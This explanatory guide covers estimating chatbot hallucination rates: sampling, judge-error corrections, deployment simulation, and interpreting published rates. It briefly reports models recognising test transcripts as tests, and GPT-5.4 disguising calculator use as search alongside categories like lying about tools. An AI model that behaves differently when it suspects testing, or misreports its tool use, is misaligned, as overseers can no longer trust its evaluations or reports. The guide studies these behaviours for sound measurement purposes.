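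OpenAI's later models cast some doubt on its claim that the problem has "a straightforward fix". GPT-5.5 had its 86% hallucination rate seven months after the post. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The rate then fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. OpenAI could reply that accuracy tests still dominated while it was developing the earlier models. Either way, Astra shows that a developer can reduce guessing without making a model less accurate.

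Better tests also wouldn't change what users reward. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on people's votes made its wrong answers more persuasive. Customers may well give "I don't know" a thumbs-down even when it is the right reply, so a company that trained its bot on those ratings could bring back the guessing that a better test had discouraged.

A shop can replace the points with money for its own bot. Suppose a wrong return deadline costs the shop an average of $40 in refunds and lost sales, passing the customer to staff costs $4, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the bot's chance of being right is p, the average cost of answering is (1 − p) × $40, which is less than $4 only if p is above 90%. For a question about opening hours, where a mistake might cost just $8, the threshold falls to 50%. With a single threshold for every question, the bot would pass too many questions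 about opening hours to staff or answer too many about deadlines itself.

These thresholds work only if the bot's confidence is calibrated, meaning about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. OpenAI points out that this doesn't require a large model, since a small one that knows no Māori can easily tell that it can't answer a question in Māori. The shop can test calibration by taking answers that staff have already checked, grouping them by the bot's stated confidence, and calculating the share that were right in each group. If only 70% of the answers in the 90% group were right, the bot should pass more questions about deadlines to staff.

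## How to estimate the rate in live conversations

A shop that wants to know how many customers get a wrong answer from its returns bot has to check a sample of the bot's real conversations. Testing the bot on the same 200 questions before every update doesn't measure this. The live rate is the share of all the bot's answers to customers that contain at least one unsupported claim.

### Why a fixed test set gives a different rate

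A test set contains only the questions its writer thought of. Customers also put two questions in one message, refer back to something the bot said earlier, or ask about a promotion that started yesterday. The shop's documents also change. If the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, a test with "30 days" still in its answer key will mark the correct answer wrong.

The mix of topics matters even if every test question is realistic. Suppose the returns bot gives bad answers to 2% of routine questions and 12% of questions about sale items. If sale items make up a tenth of the test set, the bot's error rate on it is 3% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12%). In January, after the Christmas sales, 40% of customers ask about sale items, so the live rate is 6%, but the test would still give 3%.

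OpenAI tests new models on deliberately hard "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the results with live traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They found 13 cases in which the live rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Results on the challenging prompts matched the direction of the change in seven cases and showed no change in three. In another case, the direction was wrong. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on these prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in live use.

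Models can often detect that they are being tested, which might change their behaviour. When the same researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled about 99% or more of the traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A plain question about returns is probably harder to recognise as a test. A fixed test set is still a good way to compare two versions of a bot, since both answer the same questions.

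### Drawing the sample

The simplest sound method is uniform random sampling, which gives every answer the same chance of being picked. The shop lists all the answers its bot gave in a month and has software pick 500 at random. Checking the first 500 answers of the month would be easier, but it would miss answers about a promotion that started in the third week.

Evaluators should sample from a list of answers rather than a list of conversations. Suppose 900 conversations contain one answer each, and 2% of those answers are bad, while 100 conversations contain ten answers each, and 10% of those are bad. The bot has given 118 bad answers out of 1,900, or 6.2%. If evaluators picked conversations at random and checked one answer from each, they would expect to find a rate of only 2.8%, because the long conversations contain more than half of the answers but make up a tenth of the conversations.

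A uniform sample may include few answers on the topics that matter most. The shop can take extra answers from a risky topic if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the bot gives 50,000 answers in three months, 45,000 on routine questions and 5,000 on sale items, and staff check 250 of each:

| | Answers given | Checked | Bad | Each checked answer represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 45,000 | 250 | 5 (2%) | 180 answers |
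| Sale items | 5,000 | 250 | 30 (12%) | 20 answers |

Staff found 35 bad answers among the 500, or 7%, but this overstates the live rate because half the sample is about sale items. Weighting each answer by the number of live answers it represents gives (5 × 180 + 30 × 20) ÷ 50,000, or 3%. Sampling more sale-item answers reduces the uncertainty in their rate from about nine points either way to four, but slightly increases the uncertainty in the overall rate, from 1.5 points to 1.6.

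Complaints can't replace a random sample. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 400 of them bad, and customers complain about 10% of the bad answers and 0.5% of the good ones. The shop receives 88 complaints, 40 of them about bad answers. So 45% of complaints are justified, and 0.9% of answers drew a complaint. Neither figure is close to the true rate of 4%. Reweighting doesn't help, because the shop doesn't know how likely a customer is to complain about each kind of error.

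OpenAI has the same problem with its main test of factual accuracy, which uses ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the test's error rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production" and that the true rates are probably much lower. OpenAI uses the test to compare models, recording whether a new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. This could make the new model look better than it is if the older model didn't answer the questions again, since even the older model wouldn't repeat every mistake.

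Privacy also limits what a sample can represent. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and conversations with file attachments, so their rates best describe the remaining traffic. Software removed identifying information from the chats they used. A shop that samples only customers who consent should check whether those customers ask about the same topics as everyone else. It should also remove names and order numbers before staff read the chats, but if it deletes a purchase date, nobody can check a deadline the bot gave. Moving all the dates in a chat by the same number of days usually avoids this problem.

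### How precise the estimate is

Two random samples from the same month will give slightly different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows how much this matters: if the shop drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a share p of n answers, the usual approximation is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a judge flags 8% of 1,000 answers, the 95% interval is 6.3% to 9.7%. To halve its width, the shop would need four times as many answers. The total number of answers the bot has given hardly affects the interval as long as the sample is a small part of that total. The interval describes only how often the judge flags answers, whether or not those flags are correct.

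The formula fails when the sample contains no bad answers, because it then gives zero plus or minus zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no bad answers in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean sample of that size is still compatible with a live rate of about 1%. For any clean sample, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers. This assumes that whoever checks the answers catches every bad one. If they catch only 80%, the limit for 300 answers rises to about 1.25%.

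Estimating the uncertainty takes more care when counting claims than when counting answers, because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answer. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 answers with five claims each and finds that 4% of the 5,000 claims are unsupported. Treating these as 5,000 independent results gives an uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points. In the extreme case where the claims in each answer are either all supported or all unsupported, the shop has only 1,000 independent results, and the uncertainty is 1.2 percentage points.

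The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by reusing the sample, can deal with this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends resampling the unit that matches the evaluation's design. For the returns bot, a program would pick 1,000 answers at random from the 1,000 in the sample, allowing repeats and keeping all the claims in each, and then calculate the rate. It would repeat both steps several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the shop had sampled whole conversations, the program should pick whole conversations too.

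### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the shop's judge gives one verdict per answer, catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 4% of answers are bad, it flags 8%, because its false alarms far outnumber the bad answers it misses. The shop can work backwards from the flags with a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

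corrected rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of bad answers caught − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Dividing by 0.75 also widens the uncertainty from 1.7 points to 2.2. If the judge had flagged only 3% of answers, the formula would give a negative rate, which the shop should report as zero.

This still treats the judge's error rates as known, although the shop has to estimate them from answers that staff have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this second source of doubt. In its basic form, the standard error is:

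√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/g + r² × s(1 − s)/b ) ÷ (s − f)

The judge flags a share p of n answers, and r is the rate after correcting for the judge's errors. The judge wrongly flags a share f of g good answers and correctly flags a share s of b bad ones. The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error of r. If staff have labelled 200 good answers and 50 bad ones, the margin doubles to about 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 8.5%.

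Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. A rate measured at 5% on only 200 good answers could really be 8%, in which case every flag might be a false alarm. Judging 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would reduce the uncertainty only from 4.5 points to 4.0, while labelling 1,000 good answers instead of 200 would reduce it to 2.9. For a team that can label only a few hundred answers, Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing them between good and bad, which here gives about six good answers for each bad one.

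The correction is worth making despite these wide intervals. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones, with 10,000 runs at each of 21 levels of accuracy. Their corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

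Reusing one set of error rates for two versions of a bot is riskier. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of the old version's good answers but 8% of the new version's, perhaps because the new answers are longer. If both versions give 4% bad answers, the judge flags 10.9% of the new version's answers. Correcting that figure with the old false-alarm rate gives an estimate of 7.8% bad answers, so the new version looks almost twice as bad as the old one.

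Fiedler found a similar failure in real data, using two judges to mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To measure a judge's quality, Fiedler adds the share of right answers it classifies correctly to the share of wrong answers it classifies correctly, then subtracts 1. The result, J, is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for guessing and 0.75 for the shop's judge. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In that subject, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model and distrusting the correction when J is low or differs between models. A shop would therefore need to label some answers from every version it compares.

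### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels differently. It doesn't estimate the judge's two error rates. It measures how far the judge's total is from the staff's total on a small random sample, then subtracts that gap from the judge's result on the large sample:

PPI estimate = share flagged in the large sample − (share flagged in the labelled sample − share bad in the labelled sample)

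Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 answers. Staff label another 300 at random and find 12 bad ones (4%), while the judge flags 27 of the same 300 (9%). The judge's rate is five percentage points too high on the labelled sample, so the estimate is 8% − 5% = 3%.

This gives the judge a lot of influence, which is unwise if it makes many mistakes. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the staff's result and uses only a fraction λ (lambda) of the judge's information:

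PPI++ estimate = share bad in the labelled sample + λ × (share flagged in the large sample − share flagged in the labelled sample)

This is the same as basic PPI when λ is 1 and ignores the judge when λ is 0. For this judge and these sample sizes, a λ of about 0.38 gives the most precise estimate, which is 4% + 0.38 × (8% − 9%), or 3.6%. The labelled sample had slightly more flags than usual, so the method assumes it probably had slightly more bad answers too.

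Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods. They proved that in large samples PPI is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their formulas give these results for the returns bot if its true rate is 4% and staff label 300 random answers:

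| Method | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction of 10,000 verdicts | ±3.5 points |
| Basic PPI | ±2.7 points |
| The 300 human labels alone | ±2.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.9 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge are less precise than ignoring it. When bad answers are rare, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and correcting for them adds more uncertainty than the extra 10,000 answers remove. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with people's votes on Chatbot Arena and also found that human labels alone would have been more precise than corrected verdicts from any of the judges. But on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help.

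PPI++ makes the 300 labels about as useful as 420 labels without a judge, a modest gain from so many verdicts. With a judge that caught 90% of bad answers and wrongly flagged only 1% of good ones, the same 300 labels would be about as useful as 930. The shop may therefore gain more from improving its judge's instructions than from running the judge on more conversations.

PPI also needs fresh labels. Suppose staff labelled their sample when 4% of answers were bad, and the rate has since doubled to 8%. The judge now flags 11% of answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right rate of 8%, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. With perfectly measured but outdated labels, basic PPI gives 7% and PPI++ gives 5.1%, because PPI++ relies most on the old labels. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction for this reason. It also suits cases where the shop has deliberately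 added bad answers to the labelled set. PPI++ is better if staff can label a new random sample every month.

Most of these methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although some recent versions relax this. Under that assumption, staff can't choose each day's answers by looking for more of the errors they found the day before.

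### Replaying old conversations with a new version

A live sample reveals a bad update only after customers have used it. OpenAI tries to estimate a new model's live behaviour before release by replaying past conversations, which it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol using this method. The researchers took a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow their data to be used this way. They removed the last reply from each conversation and had the new model write a replacement. A separate model then labelled the new replies for disallowed content, such as harassment, which OpenAI predicted would appear in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies.

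The card gives the method's median error as a factor of 1.2, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically come out at 12 or 8.3. This figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the results with its real replies, so it doesn't measure how well OpenAI predicts a new model. The company couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the procedure too much. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median factor of 1.5 for forecasts of earlier models.

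Some forecasts were much less accurate. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

OpenAI believes the method could simulate "any deployment-time model property", but doesn't use it to forecast ordinary factual errors. The GPT-5.6 card applies it to several kinds of dishonesty, including "fabricated facts", with a median error of 1.5 across the group. A reply counts as fabricated only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue, so a reply from a bot that misread the returns policy and believed its answer would not count. The company also warns that the judge for this category is less precise than its other judges.

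Williams and colleagues published forecasts for the same category and two related ones, which they fixed before looking at GPT-5.4's live results. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |

The forecast for fabricated facts had the wrong direction and was less accurate than assuming no change. The forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple was excellent. This category covers replies that misstate or invent a tool's output, so of the three it is the closest match for a returns bot that misreports its search results. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5,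 beating that assumption in eight of 11 such categories. The method therefore seems more useful for spotting large changes than for predicting an exact rate.

A shop could do the same on a smaller scale by replaying 1,000 recent questions through both the old and new versions of its bot. It should compare the two simulated rates, as OpenAI does, because faults in the simulation should affect both. The new version must have the documents it will use after launch. OpenAI's largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real systems, so a replay without the live search step might miss the shop's most common problem.

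Replaying one answer at a time also has limits. The earlier replies in a conversation come from the old bot, so the new one may repeat a mistake that it wouldn't have made itself. Customers might also have asked a different follow-up question after a better first answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

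A new shop has no past conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had doubted that WildChat would work, because people may not volunteer sensitive chats and now use chatbots differently. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. General chats would probably be less useful for a returns bot, since few of them are about a shop's policies.

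### Telling drift from a worse bot

The live rate can drift without any change to the bot. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. A shop that compares the week before an update with the week after could easily mistake a change in what customers asked for an effect of the update. Giving each version to a random half of customers at the same time avoids this.

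If that isn't possible, the shop can at least separate a change in topics from a change in the bot. In January, the returns bot's live rate rose from 3% to 6% because more customers asked about sale items. Applying January's error rates to the earlier mix of topics gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%, the same as before. The bot was no worse on either topic, but its error rate is higher on sale items, so the shop should start with its pages on those.

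The shop also needs to check enough answers to detect a change in the rate. If staff check 500 random answers each month, the uncertainty in a rise from 3% to 6% is about 2.6 points, just small enough to show that the rate went up. A rise from 3% to 4% would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

An apparent change in the rate may also come from the judge. Each month, the shop can have the judge re-mark the same few hundred stored answers, using the evidence from when the bot wrote them. If many verdicts change, the judge has changed. Even if few do, the judge still needs checking on new kinds of questions.

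## What published hallucination rates measure

A shop can measure its bot's live rate only once customers are using it. Before that it has to choose a model, and the hallucination rates it can look up come from developers, testing companies and journalists. These rates differ enormously even for a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that came out with GPT-5, and its charts include all of these results for o3, an older reasoning model, and for its successor, gpt-5-thinking:

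| Test | Search | What the rate counts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | Off | Questions answered wrongly | 46% | 40% |
| Biographies | Off | Incorrect claims | 24.2% | 3.7% |
| Typical ChatGPT prompts | On | Answers with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Typical ChatGPT prompts | On | Incorrect claims | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Biographies | On | Incorrect claims | 5.7% | 1.0% |

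The biography rates come from two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* gives o3 yet another rate, 33%, from an earlier OpenAI test. All six of o3's rates could be correct. To know what any of them means, a reader has to ask:

1. Which questions did the model answer?
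2. What evidence did the judge check the answers against?
3. Is the unit a claim, an answer or a question?
4. What is the denominator, and does it include questions the model declined?
5. Who or what was the judge?
6. Could the model search the web?

Without search, o3's error rate on biographies was four times as high. The denominator matters most on SimpleQA, where the total includes questions the model declined. gpt-5-thinking got 55% of them right and 40% wrong, so it declined only about 5%. The measured improvement over o3 also depends on the test. gpt-5-thinking made 85% fewer errors than o3 on biographies without search, but only 13% fewer on SimpleQA.

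The required format of an answer can change a hallucination rate. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often GPT-5.2 Thinking answered questions about images that had been removed from the prompt. It answered 54% of the time when the format was flexible and 88.8% of the time when it was strict, as with "Only output an integer". A returns bot that has to reply with a single date might invent one for the same reason.

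### OpenAI's rates for typical ChatGPT prompts

The most relevant of these tests for a deployed chatbot uses prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered with search on. A grading model, which could also search the web, then extracted the factual claims and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results, including those for gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, and its predecessor GPT-4o:

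| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% and 4.8% look almost the same, but the claim rate includes minor errors and the answer rate doesn't. If 7.2 claims per answer were correct and 4.5% of all claims were not, the average answer contained about 7.5 claims, 0.34 of them incorrect. If no answer had more than one error, 34% of answers would have contained one. The share of answers with any error could therefore be anywhere from 4.8% to 34%.

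The number of correct claims helps show whether a model improved partly by saying less. GPT-4o made about 1.0 incorrect claims per answer and gpt-5-main about 0.63, a drop of 38%. But the share of claims that were incorrect fell by only 26%, because gpt-5-main also made fewer claims overall, including slightly fewer correct ones.

OpenAI validated the grader by having people independently assess claims it had extracted. Their assessments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. This is somewhat reassuring, but inspecting disagreements can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed.

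The 75% agreement rate also can't be used to correct the 4.5%, because it doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. The sample also probably contained a much higher share of suspect claims than gpt-5-thinking's usual answers. If the grader flagged more claims than people did, it must have flagged at least 12.5% of the sample to disagree with them on 25%.

Because the grader checked claims against the web, these are rates of factual error, not of grounding in a company's own documents.

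### The same model four months later

In December 2025, OpenAI retested gpt-5-thinking for the GPT-5.2 card, which shows the results in charts. Lyubimova reports that 1.1% of the model's claims were incorrect and that 7.3% of its answers had a major error. Since August, the share of incorrect claims had fallen by three-quarters, while the share of answers with a major error had risen by half.

The test had probably changed, since the model is unlikely to have become so much better and so much worse at once. The card describes both measures in nearly the same words as in August and doesn't explain the difference. It notes that results for older models come from their latest versions and may "vary slightly" from those at launch, but these changes are larger than that.

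A larger number of claims per answer could explain most of the change between August and December. In August, the model made about seven incorrect claims, most presumably minor, for every answer with a major error. If that ratio still held in December, each answer would have contained about 47 claims. The model may have written longer answers, or the grader may have split them more finely. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, supports this explanation. It describes a test on ChatGPT queries with search on and maximum reasoning effort, and says claim-level rates are "far lower" than answer-level rates because most answers contain many claims. In August the two rates had been nearly equal.

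The grader may also have started to count more errors as major. If answers still had about 7.5 claims, they would have contained only 0.083 incorrect claims on average. For 7.3% of answers to contain a major error, nearly all of those incorrect claims would have had to be major errors in separate answers. OpenAI may also have changed the prompts.

News coverage of GPT-5.2 added further rates. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported the launch test, and *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, relayed figures from Mashable that apparently come from a test without search:

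| What the report counts | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims (Lyubimova) | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error (Lyubimova) | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Answers with an error (The Decoder) | Not given | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| "Hallucinations", search off (*GPT‑5.2*) | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 with search and better without it. A shop whose bot can't search the web could therefore choose the worse model if it looked only at the results with search. GPT-5.2's improvement also depends on the baseline. It gave 34% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5. In its launch post, OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 and reported a 30% reduction, which matches The Decoder's figures.

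### What a relative reduction hides

In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI announced that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction was 37.3%.

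A 52.5% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%. In the first case, about one claim in ten would still be wrong, and a shop would need staff to check the bot's answers. "Fewer hallucinated claims" is also ambiguous, because a model can make fewer incorrect claims by writing shorter answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) charts the absolute rates, but they come from deliberately difficult prompts, and the company warns that they don't reflect how often errors occur in ChatGPT.

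That card also changed the answer-level rate to include answers with any factual error, while the GPT-5.2 card counted only answers with a major one. The new definition could have raised the rate even if the model and the prompts had stayed the same.

The reduction in errors per claim can differ greatly from the reduction in answers containing an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) tested a different GPT-5.5 model on conversations that users had flagged. The model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

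An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the old model makes ten claims per answer and 10% of them are wrong. If errors are independent, 65% of its answers contain at least one. The new model gets 7.7% of its claims wrong, a 23% reduction, but makes 12.5 claims per answer, so about 63% of its answers contain an error, a relative reduction of 3%. A customer is almost as likely as before to receive an answer with an error, though a longer answer may also be more useful.

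OpenAI's wording probably means that incorrect claims became 23% rarer, as in this example. A literal 23% increase in the chance of being correct would be possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims had been correct, because the same increase from a higher rate would exceed 100%.

Combining reductions from successive cards is also unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three difficult sets of prompts. Together with the earlier 52.5%, this would suggest that Sol made 81% fewer high-stakes errors than GPT-5.3 Instant. But the calculation assumes that OpenAI used the same prompts, grader and version of GPT-5.5 Instant both times. The August card's section on safety tests warns that such details change and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable,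 and the same caution makes sense for hallucination rates.

A single percentage may not describe even one model well. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by over 60% on high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets. A retailer would learn more from the 30% figure, because questions about returns are rarely medical or legal.

### What newer cards count

OpenAI's hallucination tests have moved away from ordinary conversations. The August and December 2025 system cards used representative prompts. The GPT-5.5 Instant card instead used conversations full of factual questions, conversations that users had flagged, and high-stakes questions. In October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, reported their hallucination results under the heading "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users".

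A developer can reasonably test a model on difficult prompts. If the model gets only 1% of ordinary claims wrong, the developer needs a very large sample to detect an improvement, and a harder test reveals it with a smaller sample. But a shop that uses the model in its chatbot can't treat the results as the error rate its customers will see.

In closed-book tests published by Anthropic, where a model answers from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. A publisher could truthfully describe the newer model as more knowledgeable or as more prone to hallucination.

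An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, shows the opposite behaviour. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's card, describes a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, with questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. The model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. If it answered the rest correctly, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. The hallucination rate for the same responses would be about 18% by AA-Omniscience's formula.

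### Summaries of a supplied document

A returns bot answers from the shop's policy, so tests that supply the evidence are closer to its job. Vectara, the company behind the HHEM judge, runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries contain something that the supplied document doesn't support. The leaderboard scores each summary as a whole, so a longer summary has more chances to be counted as an error. Replacing short articles with long reports could raise every model's rate even if no model had changed.

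People often quote rates like these without describing the test that produced them. The headline of The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* gives a "0.6%–1.4% Hallucination Gap" in 2025. It doesn't identify the documents, the judge or the unit, and "gap" could mean the models' rates or the difference between them. A shop shouldn't infer from such a number that its bot will be wrong about 1% of the time.

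Bodanki, Capone and colleagues found a much higher rate when they evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' electronic records, in a group of seven hospitals. The tool produced 706 summaries of 445 hospital encounters. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their preprint.

The researchers built an automatic detector that splits each summary into small factual units and checks them. They developed it on 30 summaries, then tested it on another five, where it agreed with doctors' verdicts on 96.95% of 295 units. It then flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in the remaining 671 summaries.

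The average summary had about 60 units, seven of which were flagged. "Twelve percent of the time" is misleading because the share of summaries affected could be much higher than 12%, depending on how the flags cluster.

The detector's labels differed from the doctors' on about nine of the 295 units. If the detector erred at the same rate elsewhere, the true rate would be between about 9%, if all nine were false alarms, and about 15%, if all were missed errors. Five summaries are too few to rule out a larger difference, because one unusual record can cause many detector errors. Yesil Science calls the flagged units "fabricated", but the detector may have flagged some of them wrongly.

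The 11.79% doesn't measure coverage either. On average, the tool used 5.8% of the available notes, but hospital notes can repeat one another, so it didn't necessarily miss 94% of the important facts. When the tool regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so an error found in one version might not appear in the next.

### Audits of news and public information

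Outside auditors can ask questions that a developer might not choose. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The study followed earlier BBC research and found that the assistants routinely misrepresented news, whatever the language, country or product.

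The broadcasters defined accuracy problems broadly. Besides fabricated facts, the accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes outdated statements, events in the wrong order, false causes, and overgeneralisations. An answer can have several of these problems without inventing anything. If the returns bot applied a sale rule to all goods, the error might count as one of scope under the toolkit, but a checker that looked only for invented facts could miss it.

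Broadcasters have their own reasons to be strict about errors in AI summaries. Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News* quotes BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. This figure measures attitudes to errors rather than how often they occur.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests whether chatbots' answers stay the same over time. For the first report from its chatbot benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked several leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions.

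Models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A returns bot could similarly give one group's rule to everyone if the shop had different rules for online and high-street customers.

Asking each of the 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce about 1,500 answers per model, enough to reveal many inconsistencies but less informative than answers to 1,500 different questions. If a model always got one question wrong, that question alone would add 4.5 percentage points to its error rate.

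Full Fact (2026) separately asked models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks. The later errors are more worrying because accurate evidence was available by then. However, the charity chose topics where false information was already spreading, so the result doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat misinformation in general.

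### How 57% of financial answers failed

In September 2026, Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advice firms, asked 18 models 121 questions about money, five times each. It collected more than 10,000 answers, and the 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time on average (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*).

An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. By that standard, the returns bot's Answer B would fail because it leaves out the rule on sale items, even though everything in it is supported. Randall gives the most common reasons for failure as shares of all failures. Multiplying each by 57% gives its approximate share of all answers:

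| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
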